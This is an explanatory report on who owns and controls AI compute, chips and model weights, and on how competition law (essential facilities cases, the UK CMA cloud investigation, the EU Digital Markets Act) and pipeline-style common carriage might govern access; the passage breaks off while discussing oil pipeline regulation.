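# Access to AI compute and model weights: who controls it and how it is governed

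## The chips, data centres, weights and test facilities, and who operates them

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from data centres full of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. An evaluation facility has the staff, secure computers and test environments needed to examine a model's capabilities and safety. A few firms and public bodies control most of these resources. Everyone else, including some of the best-known AI developers, uses machines owned by others. They do so under an access regime, the rules on who may use a facility, on what terms, and who settles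 disputes.

### Chips and the firms that own them

Making an AI accelerator involves several firms. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) divides chip production into three stages, often with only a few suppliers at each: design, fabrication, and assembly, testing and packaging. Nvidia and AMD design chips for sale. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chips from these five companies provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. The four American designers leave fabrication to foundries, which are factories that make chips to order. For the most advanced accelerators, the foundry is almost always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC buys the machines that print the finest circuit patterns from a single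 supplier, ASML in the Netherlands.

There are nearly as few buyers. Nvidia has disclosed several times that four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's methodology. To compare firms that own different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts their holdings into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

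By this measure, vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because installation takes weeks or months. If chips start running one quarter after sale, roughly 16 million were in operation; if they take two quarters, 12 million were. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest US "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone held the equivalent of about five million H100s, a quarter of the world's supply, mostly in TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Epoch bases these figures on company accounts, analysts'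 reports and its own study of large data centres. Because it attributes ownership informally, the figures are good enough to rank the owners but hardly precise enough to settle a legal dispute about market share.

All of the big five except Meta are also cloud providers, companies that rent out computing capacity in data centres they own or lease. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure services, Microsoft Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon's share had fallen by three percentage points in a year, while Google's had risen by three. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX (which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI) 3%, and CoreWeave 2%. CoreWeave is the best known of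 the "neoclouds", younger firms that buy accelerators in bulk and lease them out. Synergy's shares also cover ordinary business computing, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of the market. The shares therefore indicate which companies customers deal with, but are a poor guide to who holds the accelerators.

### Job schedulers, stored weights and test facilities

Inside a data centre, software called a job scheduler queues users' tasks and assigns accelerators to them. Scientific supercomputers commonly use Slurm, an open-source program. Commercial clouds more often build on Kubernetes, which began at Google, and some of the largest firms write their own. The people who set the scheduler's priorities and quotas matter more than the choice of program, because they decide whose jobs wait. This has caused open conflict at Google. People familiar with the matter told the Wall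 Street Journal that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation and moves capacity to projects he thinks are important (carried by the Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*). Noam Shazeer, a researcher Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

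Model weights are stored as files, and a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk drive. The developer keeps a master copy, often in rented storage, and every group of machines that serves the model needs another copy in memory. The large cloud providers also sell access to models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic through their own services, so they run systems that hold working copies of some of the most valuable weights. The developer of an open-weight model gives up all control over copies by letting anyone download the weights, most often from the hosting site Hugging Face.

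Evaluation facilities own less hardware than any other part of the AI supply chain. Developers have their own test teams, and the main outside evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a few independent organisations such as METR. Outside evaluators seldom hold a model's weights. They usually test it through an interface the developer provides, so even a well-staffed government institute can test a closed model only as deeply as the developer allows.

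### Owning, running, deciding and seeing

Ownership shares alone are a poor guide to who controls a facility, because owning it, running it, deciding who uses it and seeing what they use it for are four separate powers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) draws a related distinction between legal sovereignty, which rests on jurisdiction and formal ownership, and operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. The paper is about countries and regions, but the distinction applies equally well to two companies in the same building.

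Several parties can own or have a claim on the same facility. Outside investors or the data-centre builder own part of some of xAI's sites, and a technology company that owns a cluster outright may still have pledged it to lenders as collateral. The company that operates a facility may also be different from the one that owns the chips. Google now places TPUs in other firms' data centres and has announced agreements to supply them through Oracle and Crux AI, as IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) describes. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers. A developer using that capacity has a contract with Microsoft, which has a contract with the neocloud, and the neocloud may in turn lease its site and borrow from a bank.

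The largest AI developers mostly rent the chips they use. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover research, training and inference (running a finished model for users).

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
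| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, some cloud rental |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

By these medians, OpenAI used more compute than any other developer but owned very little of it. Cloud providers also hold stakes in some of the developers they supply, which further blurs the distinction between owners and users of compute. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, the recommendation systems behind advertising and social media feeds, and many other uses that nobody has fully broken down.

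A model's developer may have no say over who uses the machines that run it. When a customer calls an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service, OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but has no operational control over the compute, as Epoch AI points out. Counting that compute would raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter, and by half at most. Companies that control compute can also decide whether a competitor gets more of it. In spring 2026 Anthropic was short of capacity and approached two competitors, Meta and SpaceX. Meta debated providing chips and decided against it for the time being. SpaceX agreed, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic took over the whole of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

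The ability to see what the chips are being used for is the power most often missing. A cloud provider knows which account has rented which machines, for how long, and how much electricity they draw, but it may not know whether the customer is training a new model or answering questions with an old one. The owner of the building may know little beyond how much power it uses, and the state knows even less unless someone is required to report to it. The width of Epoch's intervals suggests how little information reaches the public. Even for Google DeepMind, which is part of one of the most closely watched companies in the world, the upper bound is two and a half times the lower.

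### Why compute can be governed at all

Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, so rules about who may have them are hard to enforce. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that access to compute is easier to control because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a highly concentrated industry supplies it.

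Large computing clusters are much easier to detect than individual chips in transit. Large-scale training and deployment often take thousands of specialised chips in one data centre with a large power supply. When Epoch AI's count of chips sold passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, Epoch estimated that they needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI alone reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Installations of that scale are hard to hide from a grid operator or a satellite, but chips can be smuggled before they are installed. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 in breach of US export controls, though the number is highly uncertain.

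Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep others from using them by locking the building or ending a rental. No one can cut off access to model weights once many people have downloaded them, so rules to control that access must take effect before the first copy is released or leaked.

Regulators can also measure compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. TPP and Epoch's H100-equivalents are both based on a chip's rated peak speed, but real performance depends on the task, on memory and on the links between chips, so two clusters with the same score may differ a good deal in what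 they can do.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. A government that wants to influence who obtains advanced accelerators has to deal with a few designers, one dominant foundry and one maker of the critical lithography machines. Epoch's figures suggest that ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated since the paper appeared, which strengthens the practical case for governing AI through compute. It also increases the risk, raised by Sastry and colleagues, that control over compute could centralise power.

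They see three uses for these properties: helping regulators see how AI is developing, steering compute towards particular users or purposes, and enforcing prohibitions. They disagree about which measures would be desirable, and they acknowledge the limits of this approach. Better algorithms and chips reduce the amount of hardware needed for a given capability, and some narrow models could be dangerous even with very little compute. Controls create a motive for smuggling, and monitoring can expose trade secrets and private data. For these reasons, they would exempt small-scale computing and concentrate on industrial-scale facilities. That seems right, and it means that hardware rules will affect the few largest developers most and someone adapting a small open-weight model at home least.

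### The shortage of 2026

In 2026 demand for AI compute exceeded supply, and the terms of access became stricter. The cost of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to the consultancy SemiAnalysis, cited in the Hindustan Times article. Short-term prices rose faster, with an hour on a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation going from $2.75 in February to $4.08 in April. That is a 48% increase on the Ornn Compute Price Index, as reported in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

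Part of that jump was probably a rebound. At one point in the first quarter, prices for the B200, a Blackwell chip, were about 23% below their January level, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which also relies on Ornn's data. If $2.75 was close to the bottom, the January price was about $3.57, and the April price was only about 14% above that. Prices kept rising well past April. By October, B200 rents were up 111% since January and H100 rents were up 54%, according to the same report. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which also cites Ornn's data, puts the increases at 120% and 35%. Both reports took these figures from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

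Measures of chip rental prices differ enough to matter to anyone writing a price into an access rule. In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions and $3.53 at the median of advertised rates, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Still, every series rose over the year, including those for the H100, a four-year-old design that would normally have been losing value.

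Besides price, start-ups faced stricter contract terms. Earlier in the boom they could rent a cluster from Amazon without a long commitment. By 2026 cloud providers were asking for multiyear contracts with as much as 30% of the cost upfront, and sometimes for a guarantor. CoreWeave moved its smaller customers from one-year to three-year terms. Pipeline regulators use the term "contract carriage" for arrangements like this, in which customers who reserve capacity in advance get priority. It suits buyers who can predict their demand three years ahead, which few young companies can do. One start-up backed by the accelerator programme Y Combinator needed only 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract. Y Combinator then set up its own cluster.

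Large developers also rationed compute. OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora partly to free compute for coding and business products. The interface companies use to access Anthropic's Claude models was available only 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to early April, compared with the 99.99% that established clouds usually maintain. Some of the scarcity arose because buyers who feared a shortage signed for more compute than they needed, and a few later had to resell the excess.

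### Where the rules of access come from

Rules about who gets scarce computing capacity come from four sources, and more than one can apply to the same data centre. The most common source is the owner's contract. Anthropic can use Colossus 1 because SpaceX agreed to let it in, and it has no chips from Meta because Meta has not agreed to provide any.

Competition law can override an owner's refusal to give access, but rarely does. It may in some cases entitle rivals to use an essential facility, which is one they need and cannot reasonably duplicate. Legislators and regulators sometimes go further and impose common carriage, a duty to serve all who ask on equal terms, with prorationing (cutting every request by a common rule) when requests exceed capacity. They can also order structural separation, which bars the operator of a facility from competing with the firms that use it. The OECD found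 in 2025 that competition authorities in its member countries had taken little enforcement action over AI infrastructure.

State licensing can forbid a sale or rental that the owner would willingly make. US export licensing is the main example. It pushes sellers towards know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it (up to the ultimate parent company) and what it will use the service for.

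Under public allocation, a government owns the machines or has bought time on them, and officials or scientific panels award hours to applicants who could not pay the market rate.

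## Deciding whether an operator must share its facility

An operator that refuses a customer usually breaks no law, because in both the United States and the European Union even a dominant company may generally choose its trading partners. The essential facilities doctrine is a narrow exception. A developer that wants to use it to gain access to a data centre has to show that its situation resembles a handful of earlier cases, most of them about railways, electricity and telephones.

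### The American cases

In the early 1900s, 24 railways converged on St. Louis and none ran through it. Some of them jointly owned the Terminal Railroad Association, which had bought both railway bridges over the Mississippi, the main ferry company and the connecting tracks. Trains had no practical way to cross the river there without using the association's property, and another railway could become an owner only if every existing owner agreed. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the Supreme Court accepted that one shared terminal might serve the public better than several, but held that this one violated the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, because its owners could use it against their competitors.

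The Court left the association intact but ordered its owners to admit any existing or future railway to joint ownership on equal terms, to make terms of use as nearly equal as possible for railways that preferred not to buy in, and to end discriminatory charges. The owners had ninety days to agree on a plan. If they failed, the lower court would break up the system.

*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) is closer to a cloud provider's situation because it concerned a single company with its own network. Otter Tail sold electricity to households in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its franchises expired, several towns wanted to distribute power themselves, and they could have bought it from other suppliers, including the federal government. But Otter Tail owned the transmission lines, and it refused to sell the towns wholesale power or to "wheel" power from other suppliers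 (carry it over its lines for a fee). The trial court found no engineering reason for the refusals, and the Supreme Court ruled four to three that the company had used its control of transmission to protect its monopoly. The court order required Otter Tail to sell wholesale power and to wheel, and left disputes over terms to the Federal Power Commission, then the regulator. Antitrust law thus provided a remedy that the commission had no power to order itself.

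The usual statement of the doctrine comes from a federal appeals court in Chicago. MCI wanted to sell long-distance telephone services in competition with AT&T, and needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers. In *MCI Communications v. AT&T* (1983), the Seventh Circuit held that a plaintiff must prove four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
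3. The monopolist has denied the competitor use of it.
4. Providing access is feasible.

MCI met all four requirements. Nobody could sensibly lay a second set of wires to millions of homes, and AT&T could connect MCI without harming its own service. A jury awarded MCI $600 million, which the law automatically tripled to $1.8 billion. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages, and the second jury awarded $37.8 million before tripling.

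### The Supreme Court's doubts

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court made it much harder to win such a case. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. A New York law firm that bought its local service from AT&T complained that Verizon was slow to fill competitors' orders. The Court held that breaking the duty to share was not in itself an antitrust violation. It noted that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine, which lower courts had developed, and it neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine.

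The Court worried mainly that forced sharing would discourage investment. A company has less reason to build something it must share, and a rival that can demand access has less reason to build its own. The justices also thought judges were poorly equipped to set the price, quantity and other terms of a forced sale and to supervise them day to day. Forced dealing can also help competitors collude. Finally, federal and New York regulators had already dealt with the same failures, and Verizon had paid $3 million to the government and $10 million to its competitors. The Court saw no need for the essential facilities doctrine where an agency can order access.

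These reasons apply unevenly to compute. The investment argument is stronger than it was for Verizon, because the owners of AI data centres risked their capital recently and in competition with one another, while Verizon's network was built largely under a regulated monopoly. Setting a price would be somewhat easier, since rental indexes for accelerators exist, although they differ widely. The regulation argument hardly applies, because no US agency has a general power to order a cloud provider to serve a developer. If a court refused to act, the developer would have no regulator to turn to.

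*Trinko* left open one other basis for liability. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell it tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up profitable sales to hurt a small rival. *Trinko* treated that case as close to the outer limit of liability. In practice, a cloud provider takes a greater legal risk in cutting off an established customer than in turning away a new one.

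### From newspaper deliveries to Android Auto

In EU law, a refusal to share a facility can breach Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. The strict test dates from *Oscar Bronner v. Mediaprint* (1998). Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted to use the national home-delivery network of Mediaprint, a much larger publisher. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, it has no objective justification, and the service is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner had alternatives, since it could send papers by post or sell them in shops and kiosks. It also could not prove indispensability just by showing that a publisher of its size could not afford its own delivery network. It had to show that a second network would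 be uneconomic even for a publisher with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's.

The Court of Justice relaxed that test for some platforms in *Alphabet v. AGCM* (2025), the Android Auto case. Enel X, an Italian company, ran an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars. In 2018 it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, the system that shows a phone's apps on a car's dashboard. Google declined, citing security and limited engineering time, and the Italian competition authority fined Google over €102 million.

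Enel X's app could survive without Android Auto, so under *Bronner* the complaint would probably have failed. The Court held that access need not be indispensable when a dominant company has developed a platform for other companies to use as well as itself. A refusal can then be an abuse if access would make the rival's product more attractive to consumers. Google could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop the necessary software template within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate fee. The Court added that competitors' continued growth does not by itself prove that a refusal was harmless.

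A commercial cloud seems to fit the new rule, because its owner built it to rent to others. A developer refused by a dominant cloud provider would therefore not have to prove that it needs that provider to survive. But it would still have to prove dominance, which EU authorities seldom find in a company with less than 40% of a market. Google can write a template for one charging app without removing another app from the dashboard, but an accelerator assigned to one developer is unavailable to everyone else. A provider with a full data centre could therefore plausibly argue that access is impossible. The Court has not decided whether a provider could use that defence after reserving the machines for its own models.

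The judgment probably matters more for cloud software than for chips. Amazon and Microsoft run services that offer customers models from several developers, and refusing to connect a rival's model to such a service looks much like refusing to connect Enel X's app. The judgment also gives companies a reason not to rent out spare machines, since doing so may bring them under the heavier duty, while a company that keeps its cluster for its own researchers remains under *Bronner*. This would have given Meta at least one legal reason for caution when it declined to supply Anthropic.

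### A worked example: 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a developer asks Amazon, Google and Microsoft for 10,000 H100s for a year to train a model that will compete with theirs, and all three refuse. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per chip per hour, the order is worth about $240 million. It would take less than 0.1 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The developer sues in a US court and relies on *MCI*.

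The claim first fails on the requirement that a monopolist control the facility. The three companies hold 26%, 16% and 19% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, and US courts usually look for a share well above half. Under Judge Learned Hand's classic guide from the 1945 *Alcoa* case, 90% is enough, 60% is doubtful and 33% is certainly too little. The three together hold 61%, but courts have generally refused to combine separate companies' shares into a joint monopoly. The developer could argue for a narrower market in large clusters of accelerators. Google would then be the strongest target, but it holds only about a quarter of the world's supply. A complaint against Nvidia, whose sales conduct has drawn a US inquiry, might meet this requirement more easily, but Nvidia sells chips and the developer wants to rent a working cluster.

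If the three providers had agreed with one another to refuse, the developer would not need to show that any of them was a monopolist, because a different part of the Sherman Act covers agreements between competitors. *Terminal Railroad* involved a combination of competitors. But three similar refusals do not prove an agreement, and in a shortage each provider has an obvious reason of its own to refuse. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff has had to allege facts that point to collusion before the case can proceed.

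The developer has a better argument on duplication, because a data centre costs a great deal, takes years to build and needs a power connection. But the developer only has to find 10,000 accelerators somewhere, not duplicate Amazon's cloud. The providers would point to CoreWeave and other neoclouds, and to SpaceX, which took on Anthropic as a customer. The developer would reply that a cluster available in two years is useless for a model it must release this year. That is a serious commercial problem, but a temporary one, whereas no competitor could ever have sensibly copied AT&T's local wires. The court would probably side with the providers unless every neocloud had turned the developer down too.

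The example assumes a flat refusal, but a provider is more likely to offer a three-year contract with 30% of the cost due upfront. A court may treat an offer as a refusal if no reasonable customer could accept its terms. However, the Supreme Court held in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) that a company with no antitrust duty to deal has no duty to offer rivals attractive terms. To show denial, the developer should therefore ask for a specific quantity on specific dates and keep the answers. It must also compete with the company it sues, which should not be difficult to show because all three providers develop their own models.

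Feasibility is the other serious weakness. In *Hecht v. Pro-Football* (1977), a case about access to a football stadium in Washington, a federal appeals court held that an owner need not share a facility if sharing would prevent the owner from serving existing customers adequately. Accelerators are in short supply in 2026. If other customers have reserved every machine, the provider can supply the developer only by breaking its contracts with them. A court would want to see the provider's records, because idle capacity would undermine that defence, as would machines moved to the provider's own research team the week after the request.

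The claim would look stronger if a dominant provider had rented the developer 10,000 chips for years, then ended the contract when the developer launched a rival model, even though the provider had more chips sitting idle. Those facts would resemble *Aspen Skiing*. In the 2026 market, however, the developers that complain most about access are often new customers asking several suppliers at once.

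### The UK cloud investigation

Competition authorities can act without proving that a particular refusal to share is unlawful. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished the most detailed official study of cloud competition, its *Cloud Services Market Investigation*, in July 2025. The CMA found that UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and that spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for raw computing infrastructure across the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5–10%. AWS and Microsoft had both earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years.

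Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. The CMA attributed this partly to egress fees, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud, and partly to technical differences that force customers to rework their software. It also found that Microsoft could charge AWS and Google more for some of its programs than it charged its own cloud customers. The CMA illustrated the scale by calculating that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year, but it did not claim to have measured an overcharge of that size.

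These findings give the developer in the worked example only limited support, because the market power that the CMA found in AWS and Microsoft relates to the storage and processing that businesses buy every day. The CMA concluded that rented accelerators are not a substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure, and that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, use them. The developer therefore cannot assume that AWS and Microsoft have the same market shares in accelerators. The CMA also found that AI had yet to change competition in cloud services materially, though it expected AI to matter more in future. The GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK* argues that leaving out accelerated computing overlooks a critical shift in the market, given the investment that AI has attracted. The criticism has some force, although including AI chips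 would probably have raised Google's share and made the two leaders look less dominant.

The investigation group recommended that the CMA's board prioritise opening inquiries into whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. Under a UK law of 2024, that label allows the CMA to impose binding rules of conduct on a company. The board decided otherwise in March 2026. As the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out, it relied on steps that the two companies had offered to take for UK customers:

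| Issue | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Time to move data out free of charge when switching | From 60 to 180 days | From 90 to 180 days |
| Fees for moving data while using several clouds | No more than cost | No more than cost |
| Direct links to rival data centres | AWS by summer 2026, Google by early 2027 | Google first, Microsoft in summer 2026 |
| Rivals' requests for technical compatibility | New formal process | Existing channels |

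The companies agreed to write the promises on data fees into UK customers' contracts, so customers can enforce them even though the CMA cannot. The board acknowledged that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen" and planned to review progress after six months. The changes make it cheaper to leave a provider or use a second one, which helps a developer with a large training dataset in one cloud and an offer of chips in another. However, the package does not require either company to supply accelerators.

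The CMA's board did not pursue the binding designations its own investigators had recommended (Kirkwood 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). Mondaq's legal analysis, *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*, suggests that the decision will raise doubts about whether the CMA is using its new powers enough. The CMA defended the decision as the fastest way to get results and kept the option of a formal inquiry. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's UK business, took no part in the decision.

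The board was less satisfied with Microsoft's software licensing, where it saw no material progress, and it was due to open an inquiry into the company's business software in May 2026. In October, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) provisionally supported giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. The designation could eventually make it cheaper to run Windows and other Microsoft programs on rival clouds, but it would not cover access to AI chips.

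### AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) lets the European Commission designate large platforms as "gatekeepers" and impose duties on them in advance. A platform normally qualifies by size, and one of the thresholds is 45 million monthly users in the EU. This threshold suits social networks better than cloud services, whose direct customers are mostly businesses. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds if it is an important gateway with an entrenched position. In November 2025 it opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft's Azure on that basis. It also opened a third into whether the DMA suits cloud services (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025).

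In June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that it should designate them. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) called AWS and Azure the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, and an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The Commission's reasons included high switching costs and investment that seemed to have significantly outpaced competitors', according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. It also considered the two companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud. A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in that choice. The market may have changed between the two investigations, or the authorities may have weighed similar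 evidence differently.

The designations were still not final at the end of November 2026. Two people with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the Commission was set to confirm them within weeks (*Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, carried by CNA). They expected new conditions for cloud services on top of the DMA's existing duties, but gave no details. The companies would then have six months to comply.

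The existing duties would help customers move their data, connect services from different suppliers and avoid some forms of favouritism, but they would not give a developer a right to capacity. The DMA requires gatekeepers to offer business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms of access only for app stores, search engines and social networks. Extending that duty to clouds would take a further legal step, and the Commission's third investigation is the natural place to consider it.

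### Should a statute require providers to share?

The case for a statutory duty starts with the weaknesses of antitrust litigation, one of which is that it is slow. MCI sued in 1974 and won its appeal in 1983. Enel X asked for access to Android Auto in 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. An accelerator can lose much of its competitive value in less time. A statute could also cover several large providers together without proof that any one of them is a monopolist, and it could let an agency with engineers and access to the companies' accounts set prices. This would meet the objection in *Trinko* to having judges set prices, though an agency can get them wrong too.

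Electricity offers a precedent. In the decades after *Otter Tail*, Congress gave the federal energy regulator power to order utilities to transmit electricity for others (wheeling). In 1996 the regulator required utilities under its jurisdiction to open their transmission lines to others on published terms, so towns no longer had to bring separate antitrust cases to get access. The comparison is limited because a transmission network is usually a local monopoly, while a developer can rent accelerators from another continent.

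Operators reply that the market is already competitive and growing. AWS says customers in Europe have more choice in cloud services than ever (The Business Times, *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*). Amazon also warned that gatekeeper designation could discourage investment, while Microsoft objected that the Commission had overlooked the rise of Google Cloud and "risks tilting the market in an unhealthy direction" (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*). AWS argues that the EU's Data Act already sets rules on compatibility between clouds (TechRadar, *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*).

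The operators are right that new suppliers have entered and that Google has been gaining share while Amazon loses it. Growth is weaker evidence of competition than they suggest, because a market can grow by 30% a year while existing customers stay with their suppliers, which is close to what the CMA found. The CMA also looked at which suppliers new customers were choosing, and still expected the leaders to keep their positions. For accelerators, though, the operators' argument about investment is hard to dismiss. A duty to share does not produce any chips, so in a shortage any chip it gives to one developer is taken from another, and the prospect of losing capacity could discourage companies from building more.

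The evidence so far therefore gives little support for a general right to accelerators. The case is stronger for a narrower duty that would forbid providers that also develop models from refusing or delaying outside developers merely because they are competitors. Providers could still reject customers for lack of capacity, payment or security clearance. To enforce this duty, a regulator would need records of how each provider divides machines between its own teams and its customers, which even people inside these companies currently disagree about. Legislators who wanted to go further and impose common carriage would also have to decide whose allocation to cut when requests exceed supply.

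## Setting the terms of access: lessons from oil and gas pipelines

A duty to share has little effect until someone settles the price, the smallest order the operator must accept, and how to divide capacity when it runs short. For more than a century, Americans have argued over these terms for pipelines. Oil pipelines have had to serve all shippers as common carriers since 1906, while natural gas pipelines moved in the 1980s and 1990s to contract carriage, in which customers reserve capacity in advance.

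### How oil pipelines became common carriers

At the start of the twentieth century, Standard Oil owned almost all the major oil pipelines in the United States and refused to carry oil for anyone else. A producer who wanted to reach the refineries in the east had to sell the oil to Standard first, on terms Standard largely dictated. Independent refiners could not afford long pipelines of their own, and sending oil by rail cost more than by pipeline.

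Congress responded with the Hepburn Act of 1906. It declared interstate oil pipelines to be common carriers and put them under the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which until then had mainly regulated railways. A pipeline had to carry oil for anyone who made a reasonable request, charge just and reasonable rates published in a tariff, and give no shipper an undue preference. The Act also barred railways from carrying goods they had produced themselves, but Congress left pipelines out of that rule, so their owners could still compete with their own customers. According to *The Politics of U.S. Oil Pipelines* (Makholm and Olive, 2016), Senator Chester Long of Kansas persuaded his colleagues to leave them out. He argued that Standard could easily avoid the rule by transferring the oil to an affiliate, while independent oil companies would be ruined.

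When the ICC ordered pipeline companies to file their rates, Standard and several others sued. They argued that they were private businesses because they carried only oil they owned. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in the Pipe Line Cases (1914). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called the companies "common carriers now in everything but form", since they took everybody's oil to market but made the producers sell it to them first. Under the Act, the companies could leave the business, but if they stayed, they could no longer refuse to carry oil unless the producer sold it to them. The Court exempted one company, Uncle Sam Oil, which used its pipeline only to move oil from its own wells in Oklahoma to its own refinery in Kansas.

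Justice Joseph McKenna dissented. The companies had built the pipelines with their own money and had never offered to carry oil for others, and he thought taking away an owner's right to exclude people amounted to taking the property. If the owner of a small oil well could demand space in a larger company's pipeline, he asked, why couldn't any small business demand the use of a larger one's facilities?

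The exemption for the Uncle Sam Oil Company makes much the same distinction as the Android Auto judgment, between a facility that a company keeps for itself and one that it also uses to serve others. Google uses its accelerators both for its own work and to serve others, so legislators would have to decide which accelerators a duty to share would cover.

### Keeping outsiders off a common carrier

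The legal right to use a pipeline did not make using it practical. *Petroleum Pipeline Rates and Competition* (1979), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reviewed seventy years of regulation and described several ways owners could discourage outsiders.

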